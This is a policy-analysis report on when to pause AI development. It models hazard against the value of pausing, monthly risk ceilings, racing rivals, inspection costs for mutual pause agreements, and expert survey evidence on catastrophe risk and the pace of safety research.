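| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed by a month's research (m · A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of the month |
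|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing turns negative after month 15.9. By then the current system is so dangerous that living with it for another month does more harm than a month of research can offset. Less of the rise in capability also remains, so new knowledge can prevent less future harm.

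Binder's planner faces a similar trade-off, but the danger of waiting there is constant and comes from things like nuclear war. Here it comes from AI itself and grows more than twentyfold in 15 months, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger before pausing could act too late.

The cutoff depends slightly on how the lab uses its compute during the pause. If the lab shifts its capability research compute to safety, a month of pausing at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

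The overall level of danger does not affect these dates. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75, A and w would shrink in the same proportion, and the value would still reach zero in month 15.9. The productivity of safety research does affect the dates. At the start, a pause lowers risk if a month of research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard, or 2 percent a year. In month 15, a month of research has to remove nearly 5 percent.

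### Why a year's pause leaves a risk of 40 percent or 15 percent

For a longer pause, the formula has to account for the current system becoming safer as knowledge accumulates. With research at its usual level, a 12-month pause at the start cuts all later hazard by 64 percent, from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511. This corresponds to a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent without the pause.

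The 40 percent figure is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged that risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause in compute growth, then calculates how productive safety research must be for risk to fall to 40 percent, which gives the 8.3 percent a month used above.

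Gan's result depends heavily on this step. Outside assessors might lower risk by catching careless development, which has little to do with how much researchers learn in an ordinary year. If so, Gan's method overestimates how much safety research reduces risk.

The model does produce the 15 percent figure when the lab moves its capability research compute into safety for the year, raising safety's share of all compute from 5 to 55 percent. With eleven times the compute, knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute. Even so, later hazard falls by 89 percent instead of 64.

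In both cases, the lab afterwards repeats its original path a year late, though it may not want to. Compute quadruples during the year, so a lab that went back to spending half its compute on capability research would make up more than half of the lost time and do less safety research while catching up. In Gan's version of this policy, with the pause starting in month 1.5, the risk is about 20 percent.

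Rushing to catch up has one advantage in the model: the lab spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous systems. A year's pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. This result depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as in some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases, a pause followed by a rush could raise the risk.

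Safety research in Gan's model is about ten times as productive as in the running example, where risk falls by 10 percent a year. At the running example's rate, and with full-speed risk still at 75 percent, a year's pause would lower the risk only to 72 percent, or to 68 percent if the lab moved its research compute into safety.

These calculations leave out people who die of other causes during the pause, just under 0.8 percent of the world's population in a year. If loss of control meant extinction, even the fall in risk from 75 to 72 percent would save more of the people now alive than could die because of the delay. With a full-speed risk of 5 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, however, the pause would lower the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. In that case, someone who counts only existing people and expects successful AI to end most deaths immediately should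 not pause.

### When a later pause is better

A later pause could be better if safety work goes faster when researchers have a more advanced system to study, as Bostrom expects, or if knowledge gained from early systems is useless for later ones. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its research compute to safety work.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the climb | Early knowledge still useful at the end (percent) | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once (percent) | Risk if it starts in the best month (percent) |
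|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100 | 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Three times as high | 100 | 0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Same as at the start | 50 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Three times as high | 50 | 9.2 | 30.2 | 27.1 |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold. Even then, the best time for the lab to pause is about halfway through the 18 months, when it has covered less than a fifth of the capability range. Safety research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and less capability growth remains to make its results outdated. These two effects give the lab about 39 percent more usable knowledge at the end. Waiting has little downside, because only about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard comes before month 9.2.

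Choosing the best month gains 3 percentage points, much less than the 45 points gained from pausing at once. If the climb is slower and takes 36 months, the best date in the last case is month 26 and the gain is about 6 points. A planner who is unsure how safety research will develop therefore risks less by pausing somewhat too early than by waiting for the best month and missing it.

### A monthly risk ceiling and a one-year deadline

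A regulator might limit risk rather than choose a pause directly. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, which limits how long the leader can wait. Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months at every stage of the rise in capability.

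In the example, the ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. Without any safety knowledge, running the final system would alone create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve that hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling.

If the lab put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole task would take at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months before the deadline, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. The two promises are therefore incompatible if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. This limit applies under any rule, because it already assumes that the lab does only safety research for the entire period.

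A real policy also has to leave some compute for building the AI. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow its original path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, repeating the path takes an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy meets both guarantees if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If it is between 57 and 69 percent as productive, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

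Ordinary safety research would have to reduce later hazard by at least 45 percent a year for the promises to be compatible, and by 51 percent for Gan's policy to satisfy them. If it reduced hazard by 10 percent a year, as in the running example, and the final system were just as dangerous, meeting the ceiling would take at least 14 years.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. A hazard just below Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan simulates a lab that slows down only as much as the ceiling requires, the total risk falls from 75 to about 65 percent. Doing a year of safety research and then following the original path lowers the risk much further, to 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which this policy works and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

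If safety research is half as productive as assumed, and full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the simulated ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent. The lab stays under the limit each month but takes 25 months longer to finish, and the danger accumulates. (If weaker research also makes full-speed development more dangerous, with a risk of 94 percent, the ceiling lowers the risk to 88 percent but causes an even longer delay.)

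A ceiling can rule out what would otherwise be the best time to pause. In the last case of the table above, a 12-month pause stays under a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses earlier, its safety research is not yet productive enough to protect the final systems, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the ceiling.

### What customers give up

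Gan measures the cost of delay by the AI services that customers lose, and leaves out wider economic growth and medicine. The monthly value of these services is proportional to the square root of the product of the AI's quality and the compute that serves customers, so doubling either one raises the value by about 41 percent.

Under the policy that needs only 69 percent of the assumed productivity, customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the services' value over five years, because most of that value comes later, when compute is far more plentiful and the AI is better. The five-year figure understates the policy's difficulty, since a company would struggle to survive 30 months without customers. If the rise in capability takes 36 months, the five-year loss increases to 43 percent.

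Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would make the promises much easier to keep. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, the lab would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. It could then give customers 39 percent of its compute during the rise in capability. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over two years.

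This cheaper policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the stricter one at the same productivity. Gan does not estimate how much that difference matters. Counting services only in futures without a catastrophe would favour both policies over full speed, because they raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 percent to more than 90 percent.

### A rival that keeps going

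The one-year deadline stands in for a competitor that the model leaves out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, another unrefereed paper from November 2026, Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind and does not slow down.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes longer than six months. At constant research speeds, the time needed is

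**T = ln(1 + u) / δ**

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan chooses the values so that a halted leader keeps its lead for 12 months, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment. This requires about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress to come from copying, which nobody has measured.

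The lead could be much shorter if the follower can steal finished systems. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from American companies. A country that had the leader's newest model would be almost level with the leader when a pause began.

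Some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the risk for the world as a whole:

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first country to finish ends all danger (percent) | Global risk if both countries complete the climb (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29 | 94 |
| 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout | 41 | 86 |
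| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 96 |
| Capability research may use only older models | 87 | 97 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 99 |

If there is no follower, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's systems from 75 to 65 percent. With a follower, it raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent. A ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to reach almost the same high capability. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

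An early pause avoids this because both countries' systems are still fairly weak while the leader waits. But its large benefit depends on the middle column's assumption that whoever finishes first can protect everyone. If the follower later completes its own climb, the leader's pause lowers global risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

A longer lead would allow a longer pause. In Gan's model, if better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could wait a little over 15 months and bring global risk down to 18 percent, assuming again that the first to finish ends the danger. Most of the benefit comes from the longer pause, but a longer lead helps somewhat even if the leader does not use the extra months, because a follower that copies less is also further from the dangerous stages. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the United States to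 extend its lead over China to buy time for managing risks.

### How long two countries can pause together

A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research leaves a global risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, because neither country falls behind. If the first country to complete the rise in capability ends the danger, the remaining risk is 7 percent after a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent after 36 months. If both countries still have to complete the rise, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

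If two countries agree to pause, each would gain by secretly continuing while the other paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much inspection would prevent this. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch the cheater before it has overtaken the other country, the other country resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.

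Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or 2.5. If inspections uncover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and the programme needs w months to catch up, a 32 percent chance requires m · w to be at least 0.383, so inspections must be more intensive when the programme needs less time.

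Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for inspections that make at most 0.056 discoveries a month. The agreement can therefore last only while a secret programme would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. This happens even though both keep the promise and the gap in capability stays the same. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as it had at the beginning, so it can close the same gap much faster.

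| Month of the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up (months) | Inspection rate needed (discoveries a month) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough inspection to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing. The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, or month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would in principle remove this time limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor chip production as well.

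If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could hold until at least month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. After month 31.8, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A slower response would also shorten the agreement, which could hold only until month 10.9 if restarting development took two months.

The two countries could also commit to equal safety research and let inspectors verify it. This would make cooperation safer, so each country would have more to lose by cheating and would be willing to pay more for inspections. Gan estimates that equal safety research would cut the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the risk in the game extends the agreement to month 25.5.

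Closely matched rivals would find an agreement harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At the assumed price of inspections, the leader and this follower could never sustain a pause.

The date of 18.9 months is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast, because Gan has no evidence for the payoffs behind it. They assume that a mutual pause carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a race 40 percent. With the much higher risks used in the rest of the model, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would prefer to stay paused, and the rival, knowing this, would have no reason to comply. After six months of safety research, the risk from racing would be low enough to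 make the threat to restart believable.

In the game, being overtaken is also a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that secretly cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the climb first. If finishing first were all that mattered, cheating would gain the follower little, and the agreement would be easier to keep.

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree to a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's assumptions, five years is too long unless inspection becomes much cheaper or the two countries limit the growth of compute. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, but they recommend developing better verification technology now so that rivals who distrust each other could make such agreements later.

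## What is known about the numbers the models need

The death rate is the only input to the timing models that comes from good records. Estimates of launch risk and background extinction risk rely on expert judgement, and modellers have had to assume a rate of safety progress.

### Launch risk today

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

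AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

In Bostrom's basic formula, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if launch risk is above 18.6 percent. If the survey answers were estimates of launch risk today, at least a quarter of the researchers should want to wait and about half should want to launch at once.

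But the researchers estimated the danger from AI on the path they expect it to take, which may include decades of safety work or no superintelligence at all. The risk of launching a superintelligence today could be much higher. The estimates also include disempowerment, which people might survive.

Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations to the 2024 survey led to a response, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. That assumption could bias a general opinion poll, but a timing model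 needs it because launch risk is the chance of disaster if someone launches.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that when researchers describe their worries in their own words, extinction is not the main one. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about harms that seem closer.

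Other people give very different estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50 percent, but they had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent.

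*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models. Their agreement with the researchers' median adds little independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters a question closer to what the models need. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 percent if it is slow. Such a catastrophe need not cause extinction, so in that respect these figures may overstate launch risk.

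### Background extinction risk

The same panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 15 percent by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. That leaves about 5 percent for all other causes, or 0.07 percent a year. The estimates for slow progress imply almost the same non-AI risk.

On these forecasts, the background extinction risk, h, should be well below 0.07 percent, because most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would not kill everyone. Ord's estimates for human-made dangers other than AI imply about 0.1 percent a year. Ord's estimates are one author's judgements, and the panel's forecasts come from people who know about AI but may know little about pandemics or nuclear war.

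In the running example, Binder's planner would wait 41 years if h were 0.07 percent and 38 years if it were 0.1 percent. The difference is negligible for Bostrom's planner.

### The rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured how much catastrophe risk a year of safety research removes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that today's AI models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan says this is a reason for optimism but doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

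Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research, provides evidence about how fast that research can go. Estimating how much launch risk falls per year would also require knowing how much risk each finished piece of research removes. More research need not produce proportionally more safety. Gan's model assumes that eleven times as much compute produces only about twice as much safety knowledge.

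Developers have also found that newer models are harder to monitor, which suggests that some safety methods become less useful as systems change. But monitoring is only one safeguard, and nobody knows how much less effective monitoring raises the chance of catastrophe. The finding also describes what happens while capabilities advance, and even if risk rises with each generation of models, it could fall during a pause in which researchers studied one generation.

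Expert forecasts give only a rough idea of how fast risk falls with delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk under slow AI progress at a fifth of the risk under rapid progress. If slow progress meant that advanced AI arrived 20 years later, and the extra time explained the whole difference, risk would fall by about 8 percent for each year of delay. If it arrived 40 years later, the rate would be about 4 percent. But part of the difference may come from AI never becoming as powerful in the slow scenario.

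In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the harm from AI over five years in two scenarios, one of which included practical, cost-effective safety measures. Comparing the scenarios could show how much experts expect those measures to help, but not how much a longer wait would help, because both scenarios cover the same five years.

A single yearly rate of safety progress may also be the wrong thing to look for. Bostrom expects safety work to go very fast for weeks or months once researchers have the actual system, stay fast for about another year, then slow down for several years and eventually become very slow. If he is right, even a good measurement of today's rate would be little help in estimating the rate that matters most.

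### Deaths, medicine and growth

About 170,000 people die every day, but estimates of how many AI could save, and how soon, are much less certain. AI might design a drug in days, but a trial would still have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug works. Direct evidence that a treatment that slows ageing also lengthens lives could take decades to gather, and approval could take as long unless regulators accepted earlier signs, such as changes in the blood.

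Most evidence about whether AI speeds up discovery still consists of people's expectations. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6 percent thought AI would bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* notes that the survey does not show that AI has accelerated research.

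The growth rates in the models, from 5 to 40 percent a year with advanced AI, are also assumptions. The timing is uncertain too. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. If fast growth depends on automating most jobs, a planner who uses the earlier date may greatly overestimate the loss from a short delay.

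### Patience and attitudes to risk

Government discount rates of 2 to 4 percent are only a rough guide to pure impatience, because an economic discount rate can include practical reasons for preferring earlier benefits. People also may not have a constant rate. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain this hesitation. A planner with this kind of impatience might set a launch date and then postpone it each time it arrived.

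Bostrom's range for risk aversion over life-years, 0.15 to 0.35, comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, just as the studies that put γ over consumption above 1 involve ordinary levels of wealth. His main utility function and his exponential alternative can give different results for much longer or better lives. In the running example, with a 1.5 percent discount rate and life ten times as good after launch, the best delay is about 8 years with the main function and 13 with the exponential one.

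### How long developers have waited

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, which he thought could allow an extra year or two for safety work. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving thought the proposal did not go far enough, and said companies could stop without waiting for others.

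The pauses companies had announced by then were much shorter. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In the basic version of the running example, where the best delay is 9.4 years, a one-year delay yields roughly a quarter of the possible gain in expected life. A two-year delay yields roughly 45 percent, and a two-week delay roughly 1 percent. A delay of one or two years would be best if the risk of launching today were 21 to 23 percent instead of 50 percent.

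This formula assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch, so the company pauses are not really delays of the kind it describes. Because Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system, he would expect a year or two of waiting to achieve more at that stage than now.

Developers may not be able to wait that long on their own. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead. A longer pause would need cooperation, and one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such cooperation could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

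### Which input changes the answer most

The next table varies one input at a time in Bostrom's single-date formula. It starts from the running example with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, for which the best delay is 6.7 years.

| Input | Range | Best delay at the low end (years) | Best delay at the high end (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch risk today | 5 to 75 percent | 0 | 10.5 |
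| Yearly fall in launch risk | 1 to 64 percent | 0 | 2.6 |
| Quality of life after launch, compared with now | 1 to 10 times | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Yearly death rate before launch | 0.8 to 2.5 percent | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Discount rate | 0 to 5 percent | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected years of life after a successful launch | 60 to unlimited | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Risk aversion over life-years | 0.15 to 0.35 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
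| Background extinction risk | 0.003 to 0.1 percent a year | 6.7 | 6.5 |

*The results for risk aversion come from a numerical search. The formula itself assumes none.*

The highest launch risk, 75 percent, is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the fastest safety progress, 64 percent a year, is Gan's assumption. In the second row, the best delay is longest, at 6.7 years, when risk falls by about 9 percent a year, and is shorter at both ends of the range.

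Launch risk has the largest effect when only one input changes. But how much the rate of safety progress matters depends on how high that risk is:

| Launch risk today (percent) | Risk falls 1 percent a year | 5 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 64 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

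*Best delay in years, with the other inputs as before.*

If today's risk is 75 percent, the best delay ranges from 3 to almost 21 years depending on the rate of safety progress, a wider range than for any input in the first table. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10 percent, and at that level of risk the planner should launch at once in four of the five cases.

A planner who doesn't know how fast safety research will lower the risk can still compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose today's risk is 50 percent and research will lower it by either 1 or 10 percent a year. If the planner waits 6.7 years and progress is slow, the expected value of people's remaining lives is about 9 percent lower than with an immediate launch. If the planner launches at once when progress would have been fast, the loss is about 18 percent. A planner who thought the two rates equally likely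 should therefore prefer to wait, and could launch sooner if the research was going badly.
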